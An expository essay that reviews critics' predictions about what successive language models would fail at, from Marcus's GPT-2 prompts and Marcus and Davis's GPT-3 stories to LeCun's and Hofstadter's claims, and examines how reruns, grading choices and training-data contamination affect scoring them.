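# Critics' predictions about what the next language models would fail at, and how they turned out

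## What a scored prediction is, and who made them

Language models are computer programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. ChatGPT is the best known. Since 2020 their makers have released a more capable generation every year or two. In that time, a handful of scientists have predicted in print that the next generation would still be unable to reason about everyday situations, do arithmetic, make plans, combine familiar things in unfamiliar ways, or answer without making things up. Anyone can now check these predictions against the later models. But two honest people can give the same answers opposite scores if the prediction left open which model it was about, how well the model had to do, or who would decide.

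### The models

A language model is a neural network, which is to say a very large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) that a training program tunes on examples. It works on tokens, meaning short words or fragments of words. A user types a prompt. The network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a program picks one and adds it to the text, and the network computes again with the longer text as its input. A paragraph takes a hundred or so rounds of this. In symbols, the model gives a text x₁ … xₙ the probability

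p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. Training raises the probability of the tokens that really did come next in the training text. Researchers often measure progress by perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric mean of those factors. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. OpenAI recently published the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed it as a measure of progress, according to thezvi, in *AI #197*, a weekly newsletter.

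A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same prompt can get a good answer today and a bad one tomorrow. A plain model also just continues the text it is given, so it may treat half a sentence about lost keys as the start of a comic story when the tester meant it as a quiz question.

Scaling means improving a model by adding parameters, data and computing power without changing its basic design. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. The training text grew from 46 gigabytes to 750, according to Marcus's *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-4*. Scaling lowers perplexity fairly reliably, but the critics made predictions about tasks, and nobody can tell in advance from a lower perplexity which additional tasks a model will manage.

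Since 2024 the leading companies have not only scaled up their models but also built reasoning models, which are language models trained further to write out long working before they answer. A reasoning model still produces one token at a time, but it takes its earlier working as input for each new token, so it can use more computation on harder problems and correct earlier mistakes. Such models have been at the core of AI progress for the last two years, according to OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, published in December 2026.

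Tools are a separate addition. A program running alongside the model checks its output for a request, such as a search or a few lines of code, carries it out and pastes the result into the text. To multiply 4,817 by 6,392, a model with tools can write one line of code and copy the result, while a plain model has to predict the digits of the answer.

These are the models that matter most here:

| Model | Released | What it is |
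|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | OpenAI's plain language model |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | The same basic design, over a hundred times larger |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | A descendant of GPT-3 with further training to hold a conversation |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Its successor; OpenAI never published its size |
| o1 | September 2024 | OpenAI's first reasoning model |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | In ChatGPT, a quick model and a reasoning model with a switch between them |
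| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | OpenAI's first model of the GPT-6 generation |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon, GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | The leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |

The last three came out in November: Fable 5.2 on the 9th (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), Carbon on the 10th (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026) and GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). Rankings of the three differ, so whether a forecast about "the best language model" is correct can depend on which ranking is used. Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many tests into one index, gave Fable 5.2 65 points, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Carbon 60 (Mynavi News, *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上*, 2026). Arena, a website where people vote on answers without knowing which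 model wrote them, ranked Carbon first and Fable 5.2 eighth in the last week of November (ITHome, *AI 大模型周榜*, 2026).

### The critics

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, author and entrepreneur who thinks that machines need built-in knowledge and explicit reasoning as well as learning. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, has spent his career studying common-sense reasoning and wrote the book *Rebooting AI* with Marcus. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, argues that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, holds that language models cannot plan on their own but can be useful in a larger system where another program checks the plans.

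The label "critics of deep learning" (the training of neural networks with many layers) doesn't quite fit Yann LeCun and François Chollet, since both work in the field. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for helping to found it. He objects to treating text prediction as the route to intelligence, and would rather have networks learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data. Chollet, who wrote Keras, a widely used software library for building neural networks, objects that a scaled-up language model gains skills without getting much better at learning new ones. The success of a new kind of neural network would therefore not necessarily contradict either man's view, but it might count against Marcus's, depending on how much structure its builders had put in by hand.

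### Three kinds of claim

In January 2020 Marcus published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2 had completed absurdly. He concluded that current systems "have no real sense of time, or place, or causality", and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches. *My Bet*, a 2022 post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduces most of the list. Read strictly, Marcus's piece reports on one model, gives no date and mentions no successor. It implies a prediction about later models only through its reasoning that GPT-2 failed despite enormous amounts of data and computing power, so the problem must lie in the design and more data and computing power will not fix it.

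If a later model completes every prompt on a failure list like this sensibly, the list no longer supports its conclusion, but the conclusion could still be true. Alexander granted this, using the example of ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that worked from stock replies. If you type "Hello" in the middle of a long conversation, ELIZA greets you as if you had just met. A programmer could fix that in an afternoon, and ELIZA would still have no real intelligence. Alexander's complaint was that if the conclusion can survive such a fix, the examples had never tested for the hidden quality that Marcus thought was missing.

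I think of this as a problem that cuts both ways.

A failure is evidence of a lasting defect only to the extent that a smaller model without that defect would have been unlikely to fail in the same way. If models with and without the defect would both fail, neither the list of failures nor a later success does much to tell them apart.

An explicit forecast puts its author at more risk of being shown wrong. At the end of 2022 Marcus published seven numbered predictions about GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. In one, he predicted that GPT-4 would solve many of the specific items in older tests but would still trip up in longer and more complex situations. That prediction can turn out wrong, and rerunning the old questions is not enough to test it. However, Marcus set no pass marks and named nobody to grade the predictions.

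A bet forces both sides to agree beforehand on resolution criteria, the rules for judging the outcome. Alexander had written that the muddles of DALL-E, OpenAI's program for making pictures from descriptions, would probably go away with a somewhat better language model. A reader called Vitor replied that the muddles showed the lack of an internal model of the world, offered to bet on it, and asked for ideas on "operationalization", meaning a way to turn the disagreement into something people can observe and count. According to Alexander's post, the two agreed to bet. Vitor's view was about understanding, but a bet can settle only whether certain pictures come out right by a certain day. The result therefore bears on that view only if the criteria make those pictures a good test of understanding.

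### What a prediction needs before anyone can score it

Suppose that a critic had written in December 2022: "The next language model still won't be able to multiply." Nobody could score that with confidence. Here is an invented version that somebody could:

*GPT-4, as OpenAI first releases it and without a calculator or code, will get fewer than 90 of 100 multiplications of two random four-digit numbers right. A mathematician whom both sides accept will draw the numbers and count the answers within a month of the release.*

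The prediction has a system (GPT-4 on its own, at release), a task (four-digit multiplication), a standard of success (90 out of 100), a deadline (one month) and a judge (the mathematician). If any of these were missing, the two sides could disagree about whether the prediction came true.

The system is hard to identify exactly. Marcus remarked in 2022 that OpenAI kept retuning ChatGPT in response to feedback, so the program under that name changed from month to month. Tools also matter, and the table of test scores on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page labels some rows "with tools" and others "no tools". According to the same page, many questions about biology or cybersecurity go to a different Claude model for safety reasons. Mynavi News reported that when OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, it left out nine tasks on which another model had taken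 over.

Claims from before 2024 are also harder to score on models whose reasoning cannot be switched off. Users cannot switch it off in Fable 5.2, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a blog roundup, and GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests to do so, according to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* (2026), a product directory. Neither is a strong source. If they are right, testers cannot use these two products to find out whether scaling alone would have solved a problem, because every answer comes from scaling and reasoning training together. This matters for Marcus, who predicted that scaling would help only up to a point and that trustworthy AI would need explicit tools for reasoning and planning. A language model that multiplies perfectly by running code fits his view rather well, but it would still refute a flat prediction that the next model would get its sums wrong.

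The standard of success needs a number because the models' answers vary. If a model gets a certain kind of question right 80% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong answer in ten such questions is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The same ten questions will almost always produce several right answers too, so a critic can usually find a failure to show and a defender a success. Even at 99% accuracy, a hundred questions will produce at least one error about 63% of the time. "It still makes mistakes" and "it can do this" are therefore both close to safe bets for any model that is neither perfect nor hopeless. Words such as "reliably", which Marcus used often, refer to the success rate but don't specify what rate would count.

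The deadline for a claim about the next model is that model's release. A claim that language models will *never* do something can be proven wrong at any time but never proven right, so its author gets no credit, however long the claim has been right so far.

A scored prediction also needs an impartial judge. People in this field often grade their own predictions, and having an opponent grade them is no better. Alexander graded newer models' answers to Marcus's prompts in the same post where he announced a bet that such failures would go away. The companies make claims that are just as hard to score. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president Greg Brockman said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine with the breadth of a human mind, and left users to decide whether the model met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to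 the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). His claim included a system and a date, but no task, standard or judge.

### Reruns and contamination

Most checks of the critics' claims have been reruns, in which somebody gives a later model the prompts that an earlier one failed. A rerun takes little effort, and it keeps the grader from choosing easier questions. Its main weakness is contamination, which means that a test's questions or answers are in the model's training data. Critics publish their lists of failures on the web, where other people discuss them and post the right answers, and companies collect training text from those pages. A model may then do well on a question about trophies on a table because the question was in its training data. Developers could also patch a well-known failure by hand.

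Alexander tried to guard against the patching. For each prompt, he tested Marcus's exact wording and a similar example of his own, reasoning that a model with a hand-made fix would pass the original and fail the new one. This is a sensible precaution, but the grader decides how different the new example is, and one extra question is a small sample. Random numbers are a better safeguard for tasks that allow them, such as multiplication. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, far too many for more than a fraction of their products to appear in a model's training text.

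The older a published prompt is, the more likely it is to be in a model's training data. GPT-6.2 Astra's training data runs to 18 May 2026, according to TrustList, and Fable 5.2's runs to June 2026, according to TecAdmin, so both could include any failure list published between 2020 and 2025. If a model from late 2026 passes one of the original prompts, it may have learned the general skill or only that particular answer, and the pass alone isn't enough to tell which. A failure is stronger evidence, because the model failed despite any help from its training data.

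## 2020: lists of GPT-2 and GPT-3 failures, and later reruns

Marcus's GPT-2 prompts come from *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, an essay he wrote for the online magazine The Gradient in January 2020. He presented them as a test of an old dispute. Empiricists in the tradition of John Locke hold that a mind can learn nearly everything from experience, while nativists, including Marcus, hold that it needs a good deal built in, such as some grasp of objects, space and time. GPT-2 was a network that OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, with no built-in grammar or concept of a noun. If such a system could reason, Locke's view would be more or less right.

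### GPT-2: trophies, keys and small towns

Marcus typed the start of a passage and let GPT-2 finish it. GPT-2's completions gave five as the total when one trophy was added to two on a table, and 24 as the number of cookies on four plates that held one each. Another completion put the keys of someone who had left them in a pub and gone home in a little tower in England.

In the language prompts, GPT-2 completed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with Greek, and it also gave the right languages for Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai. Marcus then tried five smaller places, which he expected to appear less often in the training text. GPT-2 gave the answer he considered correct only for Figueres, in Spain. It answered Creole for Mykonos, English for Hamburg, and Spanish for both Cleveland and Trenton.

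GPT-2's answers also changed from one try to the next. When told that Delphi is in Greece and asked what language a man from Delphi most likely speaks, it answered Greek, then Latin, then "Coptic Arabic". GPT-2's accuracy was about 20.6% on a small benchmark that Marcus had presented the month before.

When Marcus first posted the counting errors on Twitter in October 2019, LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, attributed them to a quirk of numbers, which the network had not been specifically trained on. Marcus wrote the prompts about places and causes partly in reply. He was also answering Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had told the New Yorker that predicting the next word perfectly would be equivalent to understanding. Marcus thought prediction was only one component of understanding, since knowing that a number should follow "the total number is" falls well short of working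 out what happened on the table.

Marcus wrote of the experiment that "so far it has failed", which leaves room for a later success, but he plainly didn't expect one from scaling. A month later, *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) instead proposed a hybrid design that would combine learning with stored knowledge, reasoning and explicit models of the world.

Bender and a fellow computational linguist, Alexander Koller, made a related argument that year with a thought experiment. An octopus taps an undersea cable between two islanders and learns to imitate one of them purely from the patterns in their messages. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller concluded that the octopus couldn't help, because it had never come across a bear or a stick. They tried the bear emergency and some simple sums on GPT-2, which did badly at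 both. Good advice about bears from a later model would spoil the illustration, but Bender and Koller could still deny that the model had learned meaning from form or knew what a bear was.

### GPT-3: grape juice, a table and a bathing suit

In August Marcus and Davis (2020), in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an article for MIT Technology Review, reported how GPT-3 had done on slightly longer stories. OpenAI had put off their requests for access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for them. They printed six failures:

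- You absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice to your cranberry juice. You have a cold and can't smell anything, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead."
- Your dining table is wider than the doorway. GPT-3 had you cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top half.
- A lawyer's suit trousers are stained, but a stylish bathing suit is clean. GPT-3 sent the lawyer to court in the bathing suit, where a bailiff showed the way in.
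- Your clothes are at the dry cleaner's. Where are they? "I have a lot of clothes."
- Janet wants to buy Jack a top, and Penny objects that he already has one. GPT-3 had Penny add: "He will get a top."
- You stir your lemonade with a cigarette, which turns out to be a bad idea. GPT-3 went on to the founding of the Cremation Association of North America.

Marcus and Davis thought GPT-3 ended the first passage in death because, in ordinary prose, passages about somebody who can't smell a drink and swallows it anyway often end that way. A person would have asked whether grape juice is dangerous. Marcus and Davis wrote that GPT-3 learns "correlations between words, and nothing more".

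They wrote that GPT-2 had the same weaknesses and that "a hundred times more input data" had helped "only a bit". They said more data would give a more fluent approximation to language but not trustworthy intelligence. They set no date and named no later model, but this is a general claim about what more data can achieve, so a sufficiently good successor could count against it.

The hundredfold figure is wrong, though. GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2, but by the numbers in Marcus's own two articles, the training text grew only about eleven times, from 40 gigabytes to 450. By his 2022 figures, it grew sixteen times.

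They also anticipated the objection that different wording could get the right answer. When they recast the grape juice story as a multiple-choice question about which mixtures are dangerous, GPT-3 correctly chose "safe". They replied that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work, and that the model isn't much use as an adviser if you must already know the answer to recognise the wording that produces it.

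### How they picked the six

Marcus and Davis published the full results of their 157 tests on a separate page, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). They marked 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They called these totals "essentially meaningless", with good reason, because they had written the prompts to be hard and then tried them on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They threw out the prompts it handled sensibly and kept no record of them.

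Summers-Stay ran most of the prompts at two settings, which differed mainly in temperature, or how much chance enters into the choice of each token. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most probable token, while at 0.7 it sometimes takes a less likely one. Two of the six prompts published as failures had succeeded at the other setting. At 0.7, GPT-3's output was that you would have to take the dining table apart. In its output at zero, the cigarette butt got stuck in the lemonade glass, which Marcus and Davis accepted as a reasonable bad outcome. The magazine article did not mention these successes, but it linked to the full results.

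Tiny changes to the prompt also mattered. GPT-3 failed a question about jury selection because the prompt ended with an extra space. Without the space, it correctly calculated that releasing 38 of 60 potential jurors leaves 22.

This weakens any inference from six printed failures to six things GPT-3 could not do. It also means that a rerun should not be compared with a score of zero out of six, because GPT-3 would not have scored zero on a second attempt. None of this shows that GPT-3 reasoned well, and if anything it supports the complaint about reliability.

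### The first reruns

*Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning*, a forum post, describes an early attempt to put Marcus's GPT-2 questions to GPT-3. The prompt opened with a scene in which the user talks to Stephen Hawking, "a very smart man" who answers clearly and correctly even when the questions are silly. GPT-3 answered all of Marcus's questions well. The opening made correct answers the most likely continuation, so this was an easier test than Marcus's.

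In June 2022, Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten the answers of OpenAI's then-latest version of GPT-3 to nine of the prompts that GPT-2 had failed, keeping Marcus's exact wording. Five answers were right: those about the trophies, the cookies, drinking hydrochloric acid, Mykonos and Hamburg. In the two wrong answers, the keys were now "in my purse", and a broken bottle that had lost all its water still contained a third of a litre. Alexander was unsure about the other two, in which an anvil dropped on a foot made it "tend to bleed" and the speaker from Trenton was still fluent in Spanish, so he scored the model five to seven out of nine.

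He marked fairly leniently. He gave the Hamburg answer full credit even though its speaker, who grew up there, claimed to speak fluent German and then denied being a native speaker, first in English and then in German.

The newer version scored 4.5 out of 6 on the GPT-3 stories. Four continuations now got full marks. In these, the legs came off the table, the clothes were at the dry cleaner's, the character sipped the juice to check the taste, and ash got in the lemonade. The lawyer still went to court in a bathing suit, but the text added that this would normally be inappropriate, so Alexander gave it half a mark. Penny's line about Jack became "He will like a bottom", which got no marks.

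Alexander later put the questions to a five-year-old he knew, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%. He argued that nobody concludes from a child's mistakes that the child lacks some essential component of reasoning. GPT-3's 63% was 9.5 marks out of 15, which is Alexander's strict count of five plus the 4.5. If he had used the generous count of seven, which accepts the answers about an anvil and Trenton, New Jersey, GPT-3 would have had 11.5 marks, or 77%, and beaten the child.

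### What is the right answer about Trenton?

Marcus counted Spanish as an error because most people who grow up in Trenton speak English. Alexander thought Spanish was the better guess, because Americans writing in English for other Americans hardly ever say they are fluent in English. If they mention a language, it is probably another one.

Some invented numbers make the disagreement plainer. Suppose that of 1,000 people from Trenton, 950 speak fluent English and 200 speak fluent Spanish, some of them both. Suppose that one English speaker in a thousand would ever write "I speak fluent English", and one Spanish speaker in twenty would write the same of Spanish. Then the thousand people produce about one sentence about English and ten about Spanish. Marcus was marking the probability that somebody from Trenton speaks a language:

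P(language | grew up in Trenton)

A language model computes something else:

P(language | grew up in Trenton, and wrote "I speak fluent …")

On these numbers, English is well ahead in the first comparison and behind by ten to one in the second. When Alexander changed the prompt to an unfinished sentence about the most likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, GPT-3 completed it with "English".

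By the same reasoning, GPT-2's answer for Cleveland is defensible. Its answer for Hamburg arguably is too, since a German writing in English has some reason to mention being fluent in it. Of the four small-town answers that Marcus held against GPT-2, only Creole for Mykonos is clearly bad. His prompt about a man from Delphi was a better example. It gave the country and asked directly for the most likely language, and GPT-2 still gave three different answers in three tries. Bad wording therefore doesn't explain all of GPT-2's failures, but it does make the Trenton prompt a poor test of GPT-2 and a poor basis for comparing it with GPT-3.

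Surge AI's blog post *Humans vs Gary Marcus* also discussed the Trenton item, but confused answers from two models. It quotes a longer answer, in which the speaker is a proud Latina and has worked in law enforcement for eight years, as a "mistake" that Marcus had held against GPT-3. GPT-3 wrote that passage for Alexander in 2022, whereas Marcus had complained about one word from GPT-2.

Rewording the lost-keys prompt did more to help the critics' case. Alexander tried two more versions after the purse answer. In one, GPT-3's answer was that keys left on a table in a bar would be "gone" by the next morning, which is reasonable but may not be what Marcus wanted. In the other, a direct question, its answer was that they were on the table in the bar. Alexander rightly still counted the original as a failure. If he had counted the best of three attempts, a model that was right half the time would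 have passed 87.5% of the time.

### Davis and Marcus rerun the whole list

Within days, Davis and Marcus (2022) responded with their own rerun, *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*. Alexander had tested only prompts that the old model had failed, so his test could show improvement but not deterioration. Davis and Marcus ran 80 prompts from the 2020 collection through the then-current version and got 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate had risen from 45% to 50%.

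Some answers improved in the rerun, and others got worse. When asked about flour soaked by rain, GPT-3 had suggested drying it out in 2020, while the new answer was to go to the shop. In 2020 GPT-3 had correctly counted seven frogs on a log after two left and three joined, but the new answer was five. It had also called a photograph of Andy Warhol with Gustav Klimt a fake because Klimt died before Warhol was born, but the new answer dated the photograph to no earlier than 1928. For a question about walking past a bridge, the 2020 answer was to turn back, and the new one was to continue north.

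The marking explains some of the gap between the two reruns. Here are the six magazine prompts:

| Story | GPT-3 in 2020, as printed | GPT-3 in 2020, other setting | Alexander, 2022 | Davis and Marcus, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grape juice | Failure | Failure | Success | Flawed |
| Table and doorway | Failure | Success | Success | Success |
| Bathing suit | Failure | Failure | Half mark | Failure |
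| Dry cleaner | Failure | Not run | Success | Success |
| Jack's top | Failure | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Cigarette | Failure | Success | Success | Success |

If a flawed answer earns half a mark, Davis and Marcus's column totals 3.5, one mark below Alexander's. The two bathing suit answers opened in almost the same words, but Davis and Marcus's then suggested that a court might make allowances for hot weather. Their grading was sometimes very strict and sometimes lenient. They failed sensible advice to somebody with soup and no spoon because it included asking the waiter for a fork, but passed an answer in which a teaspoon of lubricant made cranberry juice "extremely sweet and syrupy".

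If the answers were independent, samples of this size would produce a gap at least as large as the one between 45% and 50% about half the time, even if the model had not changed. The results are also consistent with a real gain of fifteen points. The rerun has a selection bias too, in the opposite direction from the one Davis and Marcus found in Alexander. They had built the 2020 list by dropping prompts that a version of GPT-3 got right, so some prompts stayed on the list only because the model happened to fail them. The same model would do better on those prompts in a second run. The rerun is therefore weak evidence either way about whether the model improved. Davis and Marcus had warned other researchers in 2020 not to use the collection to measure progress, and that warning applies to their own rerun.

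They did notice a change that hardly shows in their totals. The 2022 answers were much less bizarre, stayed on the subject and varied less from run to run. A dubious remark about court dress and an unprompted history of cremation are both failures on a strict scale, but the difference matters to somebody using the model.

### Does the exact wording matter?

In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus granted that the chance of a right answer to any given question had gone up since GPT-2, but he denied that this affected the underlying problem, which he described as a lack of "cognitive models of the world". For him, the question was whether the general phenomenon could be reproduced, regardless of what happened with the particular strings he and Davis had tested. He also raised the possibility that OpenAI had added those strings to its training data, which it kept secret.

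That suspicion had some basis. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3*, a blog post from March 2022, describes asking GPT-3 to explain meaningless correlations involving Donald Trump's tweets. At first GPT-3 made up various explanations about corn, krill and North Korean mobile phones. Later it answered the same question with the same sensible sentence every time, saying there was no known reason for the correlation. Somebody might have patched that answer in, but more general training could have had the same effect, and OpenAI had by then trained GPT-3 further on human feedback to make it follow instructions.

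Alexander tried similar examples to check whether OpenAI had patched Marcus's prompts by hand. He reported that it hadn't, but he printed none of the variants, so readers have to take his word for it. Davis and Marcus's list provides a rough check that he didn't use. If OpenAI had patched the six famous prompts, the model should have done much better on them than on the other 74. By Davis and Marcus's marks, with half credit for flawed answers, it scored 58% on the six and 55% on the rest. These scores show no sign of special treatment, but six prompts are too few to settle much, and the full list had also been online since 2020.

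Ordinary contamination is harder to rule out, because the magazine article's commentary gave the right solutions. A model that merely memorised the page would repeat GPT-3's absurd answers, which were printed next to the prompts, but it could also have learned the solutions there. For the table, the article suggested tipping it on its side or taking off the legs. In 2022 the model proposed taking off the legs when Alexander ran the prompt and turning the table sideways when Davis and Marcus did, though these are also the first two solutions most people would think of.

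Marcus had decent evidence in June 2022 for his claim about the kind of failure, since half of a broad list still went wrong and Davis easily found new cases. One of them used "Let's think step by step", a phrase that had just become popular because adding it to a prompt improved GPT-3's scores on some benchmarks. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) told GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died yesterday and asked when it would be alive again. GPT-3's step-by-step answer was nine months, the time needed for a new cow to be born. Davis also gave it several worked examples of unary notation, in which five is 11111. It wrote two and six correctly but got all four sums wrong.

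Davis described these examples as somewhat cherry-picked. The wording of the cow question also partly explains GPT-3's failure, because "when" presupposes that the cow will come back to life. Asked whether a dead cow called Bess would *ever* be alive again, GPT-3 said no. But when a variant asked when Bess would next eat grass and give milk, "in the literal sense", GPT-3 answered with burial, decomposition and Judgment Day. People often hear questions that contain false assumptions, and most can answer that a dead cow won't come back to life.

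Marcus's evidence was weaker on why the models failed. A system with no model of the world would be expected to answer half of a hard list poorly, but so would one with a patchy model that was improving. Alexander's rerun also left the cause uncertain. He attributed the gains to size, but Marcus identified the newer system as InstructGPT, the version trained on human feedback, so the better answers don't show that size alone produced them.

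### GPT-4

In March 2023 a forum user gave GPT-4 all fifteen prompts from Alexander's post and reported that it got every one right. The test was a little easier than the original, because the user first asked GPT-4 to complete the prompts in fifty words or less, which made it clear that the user wanted a short, sensible answer. Readers immediately objected that the prompts might have been in GPT-4's training data, and one replied that a couple of rephrased examples had gone just as well. A couple of examples are too few to rule out memorisation, but the result is what one would expect if GPT-4 had learned to handle this sort of story.

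The optimists were right about the prompts themselves. GPT-4 got all fifteen right, about three years after the first list. Steven Pinker, a psychologist who shares much of Marcus's nativism, had doubted in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more …* that each scaled-up GPT would avoid the blunders Marcus and Davis had found in the one before. He had added that even if this happened, it would not show that human language works like a GPT or that general intelligence was near. A perfect score on fifteen short stories doesn't settle either question.

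Marcus's broader claim needed a different test, which he had proposed in his reply. He said that if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, and it was basically the same design with more data, they would find "lots of examples" of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. He added that breaking it might take three paragraphs instead of one. But this test limits the time, not the number of attempts. Two experienced people could try several hundred prompts in a day, and a model that was right 95% of the time would fail more than a dozen of them.

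Alexander turned the bet down because he also expected them to find plenty of failures. He instead put a 66% chance on a language model based on deep learning making few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning before 2030. Such a model might, for example, beat a ten-year-old at these questions.

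## 2022 and 2023: claims that language models could never learn some things

Marcus and Davis had written that more data would not make GPT-3 trustworthy, which left open how much a larger model might learn. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a stronger claim on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022. He said that no machine trained only on text, however powerful, would learn certain simple facts about the physical world, because the text does not contain them.

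### An object on a table

Near the end of the first hour of his episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yann LeCun said it was obvious to anybody that if you push a table, an object on it moves too. "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this," he said. He concluded that a machine trained on text, even a "GPT 5000", was "never going to learn about this".

LeCun's claim about what people have written was doubtful from the start. Mechanics textbooks discuss the friction between a surface and the objects resting on it, and anyone explaining how a magician pulls away a tablecloth has to say why the plates stay in place. The claim became plainly false once a transcript of the interview went online, because LeCun explains the fact in it.

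More importantly, LeCun assumed that a model can't learn a fact from text if no text states it. But writers rely all the time on the fact that things move with whatever supports them, without saying so. For example, somebody wheels a tea trolley into the next room and pours from the pot that was on it, or shoves a desk against a door and the lamp falls off. To predict such passages well, a network has to give more probability to words that fit where the pot and the lamp have ended up. Learning the general rule would improve its predictions in all these passages, and training tends to keep changes that improve predictions. A particular network might learn the rule or a patchwork of narrower patterns, and only testing can show which, but LeCun gave no reason why the rule should be impossible to learn.

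Today's chatbots get the table question right, as anyone can check. This is weaker evidence against LeCun than it seems, because his explanation is now on the web and may be in their training data, and because the leading models also learn from images, whereas he was talking about text alone. The 2022 version of GPT-3 is a better test because OpenAI had trained it only on text. It solved Marcus and Davis's problem of getting a table through a doorway, which takes the same sort of knowledge as LeCun's example, but solutions to that problem were also online by then. A cleaner test would use a text-only model and unpublished variations, such as a marble on the table, a glass frozen to it and a lamp hanging an inch above it. When the table is pushed, the marble may roll, the glass has to move and the lamp should stay where it is, so a model couldn't pass by repeating one memorised answer.

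LeCun's pessimism about text came partly from Cyc, a project begun in the 1980s whose staff tried to write down common sense fact by fact. He called that approach basically hopeless. Fridman suggested that ten million such facts might at least give a machine a head start. LeCun pointed out that cats also know how objects behave, and he thought they learned it much as people do. He put basic physics first among the problems to solve, and whatever separates human intelligence from that of other animals at number 634.

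### Words, video and bytes

He called filling in blanks, a form of prediction, "our best shot at the moment" and credited it with the success of language systems. He wanted to apply it to video too, but said that was harder. A language model can give every word in its vocabulary a probability, but nobody can list every possible next second of a video. The possibilities form a continuum, and there are more of them the further ahead the network has to predict. He said researchers had no idea how to represent this properly, though he thought YouTube held enough footage for a machine to learn to be a cat. The obstacle he saw for video was therefore the lack of a method, rather than the lack of information he saw in text.

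LeCun returned to the programme in March 2024 and quantified the difference. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second, so a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes. He compared this with 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, which is a fiftieth as much data and would take a person 170,000 years to read. His figures are consistent, since taking in 10¹⁵ bytes at 20 megabytes a second requires about 14,000 hours, or nine and a half hours a day for four years.

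LeCun's comparison counts bytes, but most of what reaches the eye in one second repeats the second before. Text carries much more new information per byte, because people seldom write down what hasn't changed. Blind children receive far less data than sighted ones and still learn that a cup moves with the tray it sits on. The comparison is a good reason to expect gaps in what a model can learn from text, particularly about things that people do with their hands and rarely describe, but it can't establish that any given fact is in one of those gaps.

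### Questions with no sensible answer

Five months after LeCun's first interview, Douglas Hofstadter wrote an essay for The Economist, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, in which he tried GPT-3 on questions that made no sense. Hofstadter is a cognitive scientist who studies analogy and is best known for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He and a colleague, David Bender, asked when Egypt had crossed the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. GPT-3's answer was 13 October 2017. Its other answers were that fried eggs typically eat toast and fruit for breakfast, that a violin breaks into four parts when a jelly bean lands on it, and that the record for walking across the English Channel is 18 hours and 33 minutes.

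Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. He concluded that there were no concepts behind its prose, only a huge quantity of absorbed text. Unlike LeCun, he set no permanent limit, and he allowed that networks that could also see, hear and act might eventually recognise an absurd question. He said a conscious machine was at least decades away, though he asked readers not to hold him to that.

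A month later, *GPT-3 prompt for spotting nonsense questions* (Willison, 2022) described a remedy from a user called rictic, which was to tell GPT-3 in advance to answer "yo be real" if a question is nonsense. Commenters on a forum post, *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 nonsense*, tried this and got mixed results. GPT-3 correctly gave that reply to a question about a poppycock's inner confabulation, but also gave it when asked who Warren Harding's great-grandparents were, which is a legitimate question about an American president. Another commenter had the software generate twenty answers to each question and keep the most probable. GPT-3 then sensibly answered that there was no record of an undersea tunnel from Madagascar or of a visit by Galileo to San Marino, but it now answered "yo be real" when asked whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla, to which the correct answer is no.

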